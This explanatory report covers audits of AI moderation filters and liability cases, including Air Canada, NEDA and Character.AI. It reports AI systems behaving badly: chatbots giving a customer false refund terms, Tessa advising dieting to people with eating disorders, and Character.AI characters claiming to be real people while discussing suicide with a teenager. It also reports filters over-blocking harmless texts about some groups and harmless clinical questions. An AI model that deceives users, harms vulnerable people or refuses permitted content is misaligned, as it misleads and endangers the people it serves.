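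Perspective's 75% miss rate on ToxiGen is partly due to where the cut-off was set. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also calculated AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and Perspective reached 83% on ToxiGen. Its scores therefore separated the two kinds of text fairly well, but most of the hateful texts scored below the cut-off. A customer who had tested it on similar material could have lowered the cut-off and caught many more hateful texts, though it would also have flagged some harmless ones.

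Jigsaw reported an AUC of 97% to 99% for Perspective. The audit found 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published, and between 70% and 83% on the other three collections. Jigsaw's figure was accurate for texts like its own but not for the other three collections, which is the weakness in suppliers' numbers that the miss-rate formula shows.

The services also performed better on text about some groups of people than others. The next table shows the groups for which each service was best and worst at separating hateful from harmless text in ToxiGen. The measure is a version of AUC in which half the texts concern the group and half come from the whole collection.

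| Service | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Women, 86% | Black people, 68% |
| Google | Women, 76% | Disabled people, 41% |
| Microsoft | Women, 71% | LGBTQIA+ people, 49% |
| OpenAI | Disabled people, 93% | Women, 82% |
| Perspective | Women, 90% | Latinx people, 72% |

Google's service did worse than guessing on texts about disabled people. ToxiGen has 400 statements about Jewish people, half hateful and half harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of them. Overall, the services were especially likely to flag harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and they tended to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people.

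To find out why, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues changed only the word for the group in each sentence. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The average gap for "gay" was much larger, at 0.24. With a gap of that size, a harmless sentence that scores 0.3 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay", and an app with a cut-off of 0.5 would block the version with "gay". OpenAI's service had the smallest bias of this kind.

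Some of the measured errors come from the labels. Two of the researchers read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, they thought the label, not the service, was wrong in 2% to 13% of the false alarms and 7% to 12% of the misses, and they were unsure about many more. The audit covers only hate speech in English, and its texts are mostly things people write to each other, not chatbot answers. OpenAI has also replaced the version the researchers tested. The exact percentages are therefore of little use for choosing a filter in late 2026, but their variation between collections of texts is a good reason to distrust any single percentage.

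Buyers got little help from the documentation, except for Perspective's, which gave detailed advice on choosing a cut-off score. OpenAI told customers to choose carefully but didn't explain how, and Google warned, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ask whether companies that sell such services should be liable for systematic errors when they give customers so little guidance.

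### Self-harm, medical questions and wrong answers

Newer studies have tested filters on subjects that matter more than hate speech for a homework app or a companion chatbot, including self-harm. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) compares filters on 1,800 mental-health messages. OpenAI's filter caught 70% of the 131 messages about self-harm, and NVIDIA's caught 84%. But NVIDIA's filter also raised false alarms on 48% of the other messages, against 17% for OpenAI's. Because so few of the messages concerned self-harm, even OpenAI's filter produced 286 false alarms alongside 92 correct flags.

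The health-technology company Verily ran this study, and its own filter did far better than the others, catching 94% with almost no false alarms. Verily also assembled the messages, which probably gave its filter an advantage. The false-alarm figures should be read with caution, because about half of the 1,800 messages described some kind of mental-health crisis. A self-harm flag counted as false may have identified someone who needed help for another reason.

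Finding a crisis is easier than judging how serious it is. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tests how well systems sort texts into four levels of suicide risk, using F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On passive suicidal thoughts, for which there were only 54 texts, OpenAI's filter scored 0.15 and the best system, a general language model with suitable instructions, scored only 0.32. On actual attempts, the moderation services scored over 0.7 and beat the general models, but they also labelled too many milder cases as attempts, so an app meant to alert a counsellor only to attempts would send many of those cases too.

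Suppliers also disagree about what belongs in a category. *FigSIM* (2026) ran three filters on suicide-related memes. Of the memes expressing suicidal thoughts, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged 62% as self-harm, OpenAI's filter 48% and Meta's Llama Guard 39%. The memes have no labels for harmfulness, so the highest rate isn't necessarily the best. But a company that switched suppliers would change what its users can post, even if both suppliers call the category "self-harm".

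Some results are much better. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. But Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, about five times ShieldGemma's 1.3%. A buyer who compared only detection rates would miss this difference.

The medical study also tested each filter together with the language model behind it, which revealed a drawback that testing the filter alone would miss. A blocked query never reaches the model, which might have written a refusal suited to the question. A patient who asks about a dangerous dose may be better off with an explanation of the danger than with a standard error message.

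Many failures fall outside a filter's categories. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing company Giskard, collected publicly reported failures of AI applications for *RealHarm* and checked whether current guardrails and moderation systems would have prevented them. They found a significant gap. Giskard has an interest in this result because it sells testing, but the result is believable because misinformation was the most common hazard in the collection, and a filter for hate, sex, violence and self-harm isn't designed to catch a wrong answer that is polite and confident.

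### When the supplier changes or closes the service

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and never charged for it. By 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to help evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

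Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective without offering a fixed version or a log of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used a later version of Perspective to rescore a well-known collection of prompts that an earlier version had scored. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the output of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, also changed the models' ranking.

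The later version may well have been better, since slurs and coded language change and a filter has to keep up with them. But a publisher that kept its old cut-off could have blocked far fewer comments without knowing why. A supplier may also change the categories. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of comments on German newspaper sites, lists eleven for OpenAI's filter, which now has thirteen.

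Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for such a standalone tool has fallen, and it wants to work on new challenges. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026. It offers no direct help with moving to another service, but notes that various tools took inspiration from Perspective.

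Companies that built Perspective into their own products have had to tell their customers about its closure. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support site of the forum software Discourse, one forum owner learned of the closure while switching off the Perspective plugin. Someone replied that Discourse was already contacting customers. The suggested replacement was a general language model instructed to moderate. Another owner had found one such model, Gemini Flash 2.0, not good enough for their community, and someone answered that this model was several versions out of date.

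The alternatives to Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, an open tool, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's filter is free, as Perspective was, and OpenAI can likewise change the model without changing the name customers use. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight, so a company can keep using the same version for as long as it likes, even if the supplier withdraws it. They also let the company write its own definition of harm. But the company is then responsible for running the filter and for a definition that it may not be qualified to write.

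A publisher cannot simply keep its Perspective cut-off when it changes services, because a score of 0.7 means something different on another filter. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, mainly for researchers. A publisher could run some of the same texts through the replacement and look for the cut-off that flags a similar share. To compare the two services on its own comments too, it has to get Perspective's scores for them before the shutdown.

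Perspective may look worse than its rivals partly because its owner, Jigsaw, was more open about its faults. Jigsaw published its early finding that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, then ran a public competition on the problem.

### Sellers who claimed too much

Outsiders have an even harder job when a supplier's figures are false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases against two sellers of detection tools over their accuracy claims. Neither sold a moderation filter, but their customers faced the same difficulty.

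Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98% accuracy and said the tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, when guessing would give about 50%. Its model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built, trained or adjusted the model and, according to the FTC's complaint, had never tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. It had relied on results that the model's independent developers had put online.

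As both a buyer and a seller, Workado took a figure from its supplier and passed it on to its customers, and nobody checked it against marketing copy or school essays. The FTC held the company that made the claim to the public responsible for having evidence. Under the final order, which the FTC approved 3–0 in August 2025, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports for four years. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

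Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised that its AI-powered scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and could cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 American schools had the scanners. In October 2022, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

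This is the same trade-off as in the homework app's cut-off. A school could catch more knives by searching more bags, but the advertised saving in staff depended on not searching them. Ferguson (2024), then an FTC commissioner, made this point in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He also described the second part of the case, in which Evolv had promoted a report by a sports-security centre as validation by a "fully independent third party", but allegedly helped to design the test and worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings. A school that asked for independent evidence would have received that report.

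A court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. According to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may no longer make claims about detection, false alarms or test results without adequate evidence. Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice, but they got no refund for the part of the contract that had already run. Evolv's interim chief executive, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, said the inquiry concerned past marketing language and the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness.

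Schools could not cancel under the order if they had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more, or added more scanners over 45 days after first using them. The order includes no reason for these exclusions, but they make sense if those schools had a fair chance to see how the product worked. They are still a little harsh. In a month's trial, a school will quickly learn how often the scanner stops a laptop, but it will learn very little about missed knives unless somebody deliberately carries one through.

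### What a buyer can find out

A buyer of a moderation filter is in the same position. False alarms lead to complaints, but misses mostly go unnoticed until one causes harm. Published figures can still rule out a bad choice. A buyer can be expected to read which languages and categories a filter covers, ask what texts the supplier tested it on, and notice when an accuracy figure comes without a false-alarm rate.

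Testing a moderation service can reveal faults that its documentation omits. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and that its published documentation did not mention this. A publisher could not have learned from the documentation that abuse at the end of a long comment went unchecked, but could have found out in a minute by submitting a few harmless paragraphs followed by an insult.

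Measuring a miss rate takes more work. If the true rate is about 20%, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 250 harmful examples. In the homework app, where one message in a hundred is harmful, a tester would have to read about 25,000 randomly chosen messages to find that many. Writing the examples by hand is much quicker, but the test covers only the kinds of harm the writer thought of.

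Even a careful test of the filter leaves out the rest of the product. The homework app's makers need to run whole conversations through the finished app, with its system prompt and cut-offs in place, and record what appears on the pupil's screen. That would show whether the filter catches the mistakes this particular model makes, whether the app actually withholds flagged answers, and whether protection weakens after half an hour, as Kumma's did. They would need to repeat at least part of the test whenever a supplier changes something, so they depend on the supplier to tell them about changes.

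Almost any business that sells to the public can test a moderation service with a few hundred examples and some long conversations, though it would be unreasonable to expect a small one to repeat a five-million-query audit or discover that its supplier had doctored an independent report. The FTC has acted against a buyer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, that failed to test a supplier's system before relying on it.

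## Air Canada, NEDA and Rite Aid: companies that relied on a supplier's system

An organization that uses another company's system with the public, often called a deployer, may hope that someone else will be held responsible for the system's faults. Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) blamed the company that ran its chatbot. Rite Aid, which had bought facial recognition from two suppliers, disputed the FTC's account of what went wrong. How far a deployer can pass on the blame depends partly on an old legal distinction between employees and contractors.

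### Answering for a contractor's mistakes

In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, vicarious liability makes an employer liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It does not usually cover independent contractors, which are separate businesses that decide how to do a job. If a shop hires a courier firm and one of the firm's drivers hits a cyclist, the cyclist has a claim against the courier firm but usually not against the shop. The shop is liable only for its own carelessness, such as choosing a firm it knew employed unsafe drivers.

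Non-delegable duties are an exception to this rule. A company that hires a contractor to perform such a duty is still liable for the contractor's carelessness, however well it chose the contractor. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Courts are more willing to recognise a non-delegable duty when the injured person was vulnerable and in the defendant's care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled that an education authority could be liable for the carelessness of contractors who ran a school swimming lesson in which a ten-year-old girl nearly drowned.

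For a homework app with a bought filter, the application company's liability in negligence would work out like this:

| Whose carelessness caused the harm | Ordinary rule | Non-delegable duty |
|---|---|---|
| The application company's | Liable | Liable |
| Only the safety vendor's | Not liable | Liable |
| Nobody's | Not liable | Not liable |

The last row matters more for AI than for couriers, because a filter can miss a dangerous answer even when nobody was careless. English law probably doesn't treat the filter itself as the careless party. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that the taskforce concluded an AI tool is not a legal person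 and cannot be liable for anything, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. A company can still be vicariously liable for a person who uses AI negligently.

The taskforce's draft did not discuss non-delegable duties. The final version does, and *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that it uses an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, as an example. A hospital has patients in its care, much as a school has pupils. The makers of a homework app are far less in charge of a child, so a court might well refuse to extend the duty to them.

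### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong, and the answer linked to the airline's own page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the journey.

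Moffatt bought separate tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the refund within a week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada evidently expected to be able to get the chatbot changed, whoever had built it. The airline still would not pay, so Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

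In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the airline carelessly gave them untrue or misleading information, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. The duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer. On the loss, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's explanation that they would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare.

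Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, summarized this argument in his own words as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat.

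Air Canada also pointed out that customers could reach the correct rule with one click. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not give him a copy of the relevant part. The decision therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted contract term could protect a company from its chatbot's mistakes.

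Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not identify who built it. The chatbot may not have used a language model, because Moffatt's conversation with it took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT was released. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the ruling as a small step from earlier law on companies' liability for their pre-programmed tools.

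A supplier's involvement would probably not have changed the result. A company is not ordinarily liable for a contractor's carelessness, but Rivers found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care over what it told customers, so he did not need to rely on a non-delegable duty. He did not ask what tests a careful airline would have run, or whether Air Canada had run any. If other courts inferred carelessness this readily from a wrong answer, companies would come close to being strictly liable for what their chatbots say. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

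Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been ten dollars higher, because Rivers misadded the two ticket prices and replaced Moffatt's correct total of C$1,640.36 with C$1,630.36. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions without a hearing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) calls it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Other courts do not have to follow it. The decision is a clear example of how an adjudicator might reason, but Rivers had no occasion to consider a supplier's part in the mistake.

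### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

NEDA's supplier was Cass, a mental-health chatbot company that ran the chatbot Tessa for it free of charge. NEDA, a non-profit, had funded researchers to build Tessa as an interactive programme for preventing eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version the researchers tested could only choose from a limited set of prewritten answers. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team, said they had limited it deliberately because they did not consider AI ready for people with eating disorders.

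In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline, which had run for more than twenty years, and begin to shift toward the chatbot Tessa. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that these were separate decisions and NEDA had never meant to suggest a chatbot could offer the same human connection. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

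Many diet leaflets contain the same advice, but it was dangerous for the people Tessa was meant to help. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa offline within 24 hours, on 30 May.

NEDA's first explanation did not mention an upgrade. In a VentureBeat report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Thompson said that NEDA had seen nothing like this among the 5,289 people who had used Tessa, and that Cass had noticed unusual activity suggestive of an attack by malicious people or bots. It then emerged that Cass had added a generative question-and-answer feature in 2022, which let Tessa compose answers that nobody had written in advance. NEDA, Cass and the researchers disagreed about this change and about two earlier warnings:

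| Event | Michiel Rauws, head of Cass | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cass adds the generative feature (2022) | NEDA's contract covered it | Thompson: Cass never told NEDA, which would have refused |
| Tessa tells a user to swap "unhealthy" snacks for fruit (October 2022) | The advice came from the prewritten script | Fitzsimmons-Craft: her team did not write it |
| Tessa generates an answer outside NEDA's guidelines (early 2023) | NEDA reported it and Cass fixed it right away | Thompson: doesn't know which event this is |

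Both Rauws and Thompson could be telling the truth about the upgrade. A contract for a hosted service may give the supplier a general right to improve it, and a charity may sign without realising that an "improvement" could replace a fixed script with a language model. The contract's wording would help to settle this, but neither quoted it.

The earlier warnings are more awkward for NEDA. Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, supplied the screenshots of the snack advice, and NEDA passed them on. The advice was removed quickly, but NEDA then had a reason to find out how a sentence its own researchers disowned had got into a supposedly fixed script. If Rauws is right about early 2023, someone at NEDA had also seen an answer from the generative feature months before Maxwell did, whether or not the chief executive heard about it. Asking the live chatbot a few dozen test questions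 about food and weight after either event might have exposed the problem.

Both organisations apologised. The argument over Tessa took place in the press, and no court decided who was at fault. If a user had sued, the ordinary contractor rule would have fitted NEDA better than it fitted Air Canada, because NEDA had funded a cautious design and an outside company ran the chatbot and made the change. If Cass did hide the upgrade, NEDA could argue that the carelessness was Cass's alone. NEDA's own carelessness would then lie mostly in how it responded to the warnings.

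A non-delegable duty would remove that defence, but a user would struggle to establish one. NEDA offered website visitors information and a prevention programme, but did not have them in its care as a hospital has its patients. The user's best argument would be that NEDA promoted Tessa to a vulnerable group just as it was closing the helpline.

### Rite Aid and the faces on its watchlist

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its American pharmacies between 2012 and 2020. Staff built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The software compared camera images of shoppers with the watchlist and sent an alert to an employee's phone when it found a match. Most of the entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

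Two suppliers, unnamed in the FTC's (2023) complaint, provided and supported Rite Aid's technology. The first supplier's contract gave no warranty of accuracy and disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifications. Some of its alerts also carried a notice that the recipient bore the entire risk of poor performance. The second supplier's alerts described a match as only "PROBABLE" and included the warning "Discretion is advised". According to the FTC, Rite Aid asked neither supplier for evidence of accuracy before using its system. Rite Aid piloted the first system in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong.

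According to the FTC, Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. During one five-day period, a single photograph produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Another photograph, added by staff in the Bronx, produced more than a thousand, nearly all of them in or near Los Angeles. In one store, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because of a match with a picture they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees at another store stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl.

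Rite Aid had a good deal of control over these errors, even though it had not written the software. In consultation with its suppliers, it chose the score above which the system sent an alert. Its employees took or collected the photographs, many of them blurry or badly lit, although the first supplier had warned that picture quality was extremely important. Alerts generally did not show the score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from a weak one. The second system let staff record whether a match was good or bad, but they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Rite Aid therefore could not work out its false-alarm rate.

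The suppliers' disclaimers did not protect Rite Aid from the FTC. They limited what Rite Aid could claim from the suppliers, but no shopper had agreed to them. The FTC used them in its case against Rite Aid, because a company that signs a contract disclaiming a product's accuracy has good reason to test the product.

Rite Aid settled, but it told reporters that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, according to Alder, of The HIPAA Journal. It said the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings at the time of the settlement, and Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that the company did not have to pay a fine.

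The FTC's *Decision and Order*, in which Rite Aid neither admits nor denies the allegations, bans the company from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail website for five years. The ban covers use "directly or through an intermediary", so Rite Aid cannot avoid it by hiring a security firm that has its own cameras. Before using any other security system that identifies or analyses shoppers from their bodies or voices, the company must test it in conditions close to those in its shops, and it must repeat the test at least once a year. Rite Aid must also stop using a system if the company lacks sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

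The order requires Rite Aid to choose suppliers capable of meeting its requirements, and to oblige them by contract to hand over whatever information Rite Aid needs to assess the risks. A supplier that insists on keeping its test results secret therefore cannot sell such a system to Rite Aid. The order also covers every supplier that handles customers' personal data, because Rite Aid had allegedly broken a 2010 FTC order by failing to check them properly. The FTC said Rite Aid had relied on conversations alone to approve some suppliers that it considered "high risk". Rite Aid must now assess each one in writing, repeat the assessment at least every two years, and require suppliers to report a data breach within 72 hours.

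The FTC was enforcing consumer-protection law, so it did not have to decide whether the suppliers were independent contractors. Its allegations would still fit the ordinary rule that a company is liable for its own carelessness in choosing and supervising a contractor. In a private lawsuit, a shopper could also have relied on vicarious liability, because Rite Aid's own employees carried out the searches. The order goes further than the ordinary rule by specifying the required checks in advance. It does not impose a non-delegable duty, because a supplier's hidden mistake would not by itself put Rite Aid in breach.

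### Germany and Britain in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ruled much as the Canadian tribunal had, finding Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument, as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's point about the correct web page. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google planned to appeal, according to the Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

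Google had built the tool itself, so the court did not have to consider what happens when the false statement comes from a supplier's model. Few rulings deal with this directly. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that few cases about AI liability have reached the courts.

In its guidance of 9 March 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, "even if someone else designed or provides the AI agent". An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as processing refunds, with little supervision. A business may break the law if it doesn't check that its supplier has taken appropriate steps to make the agent comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to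 compensate its customers. Under this approach, NEDA's complaint that nobody had told it about an upgrade would be a weak defence for a business selling to consumers.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar conclusion about civil claims. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that a business cannot escape responsibility simply because a chatbot produced false information, but that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not have foreseen. Pinsent Masons adds that developers become more likely to be liable as their systems do more without human input. The taskforce's statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

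### Blame without knowledge or control

Making the deployer answer for everything can be unfair. NEDA could not have rewritten Cass's software and, if Thompson's account is right, did not know there was anything to rewrite. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the July 2026 paper, develops this objection. Regulation generally assumes that the company it applies to can foresee risks and take measures against them, but in an AI supply chain the company that can foresee a risk tends not to be the one that can act on it. Making one company fully responsible leaves it liable for things it could neither know about nor control.

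The paper would therefore divide responsibility according to how much each company contributed to the harm, what it knew, what it controlled and how able it was to prevent the harm, while keeping the business that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, a large supplier of AI, funded the research, but the proposal would put more responsibility on suppliers than rules that apply only to their customers would.

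Under this test, Air Canada's position would hardly change, because it knew its own refund policy, controlled its website and could have compared the two. Rite Aid would also keep most of the responsibility, since it set the threshold, supplied the photographs and told staff what to do, but its suppliers would have to explain why they sold identification systems without offering evidence that the systems worked. The test would make the biggest difference in the Tessa case. Cass would bear a large share of the responsibility because it introduced the feature, knew that it was generative and could switch it off. NEDA's share would depend on what it had learned from the earlier complaints.

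A deployer often cannot repair a fault in a supplier's system, but it can nearly always withdraw the product, as NEDA did within a day. That control partly justifies holding deployers responsible even when they don't understand the technology. But withdrawal only helps once the deployer knows something is wrong, so it also needs to monitor the system.

A test based on knowledge can put companies that monitor their systems closely at a disadvantage, because they collect evidence of their own failures while a company that barely looks can plead ignorance. The paper identifies this problem in existing regulation. Rite Aid, with two thirds of its alerts unrecorded, would have benefited from a rule based only on what it actually knew. The FTC avoided this by treating the failure to measure as a fault in itself. Any test of what a deployer knew would have to include what it could have found out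 with reasonable effort.

Regulators can also make it easier for deployers to find out about changes to a supplier's system. The paper cites a British rule that requires financial firms to ensure that companies they outsource work to disclose anything that could materially affect those companies' ability to do the work effectively and lawfully. A similar rule for health charities would have required NEDA to obtain a promise from Cass to announce major changes, leaving much less room for dispute between them. The paper warns that suppliers of AI agents may resist such terms because their products' behaviour is so hard to predict.

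The proposal concerns what regulators should demand of companies, and it would be harder to use in a claim for compensation. Someone who relapsed after following Tessa's advice would have to prove what NEDA and Cass each knew and controlled, which even NEDA and Cass could not agree on. The claim would be easier if NEDA had to pay first and then recover Cass's share, although a charity might not have the money. The person could instead sue the supplier directly, as people have done with Character.AI and the hiring-software company Workday.

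## Character.AI and Workday: when the supplier itself is sued

People who sue a supplier need a legal reason why a company they never dealt with owes them anything. The plaintiffs in two American lawsuits gave different reasons. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component in another company's chatbot app. In California, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, as the agent of employers that had turned him down. Judges let both cases against the suppliers go ahead. Garcia then settled, and Mobley's case has not reached trial.

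### A chatbot app with links to Google

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over. Setzer talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He gave up basketball and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He died by suicide in February 2024.

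Character Technologies, the company behind the app, ran its own language model. Garcia also sued Google because of its history with the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts that history from her complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. At Google, the two men developed the chatbot model LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to license the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

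Google denied making any part of the app. Its spokesperson, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, called the two companies "entirely separate". In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway nevertheless let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed.

### Whether the app is a product

Strict product liability in Florida applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Some case law supported them, since American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. For example, a mother who blamed a video game for her son's stabbing could not bring a product claim over the game's ideas. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case about a driver who hit someone, because the complaint was that the app distracted the driver, not that it expressed anything harmful.

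Conway used this distinction to sort Garcia's allegations. The characters' remarks about sex and suicide were content. The missing age check, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms (they appeared to type, and wrote "uhm") were design choices. Users' inability to exclude indecent material was also a design choice, and this complaint is close to an allegation that the app lacked a safety layer. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design.

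Content and design are hard to separate in a language model. Garcia alleged that many of the characters insisted they were real people when asked. Such a reply is content, but it is also a matter of design, because the model's makers could train it not to give that reply. A moderation filter is easier to classify because it returns a score or blocks a message. If a family sued over a message the filter missed, the safety vendor could hardly argue that they were suing over ideas. The vendor could still argue that it sells a service rather than a product, since many filters run on the vendor's own computers.

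### When the maker of a part is liable

The American rule on components is in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, writes Restatements to summarize the law, and they are not binding until a court adopts them. Under section 5, a supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if a defect in its component caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

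Otherwise, the supplier of a sound part is not liable for what a customer does with it. If a boiler maker fits an ordinary valve to a boiler that needs a stronger one, an injured person has a claim against the boiler maker, not the valve maker. This rule is the main defence for a company that sells a general-purpose model or filter.

Conway accepted that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app's model was first built at Google. On integration, Conway relied on the allegation that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's cloud services and processors. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn,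 and the court found that joint design work alone was not substantial participation.

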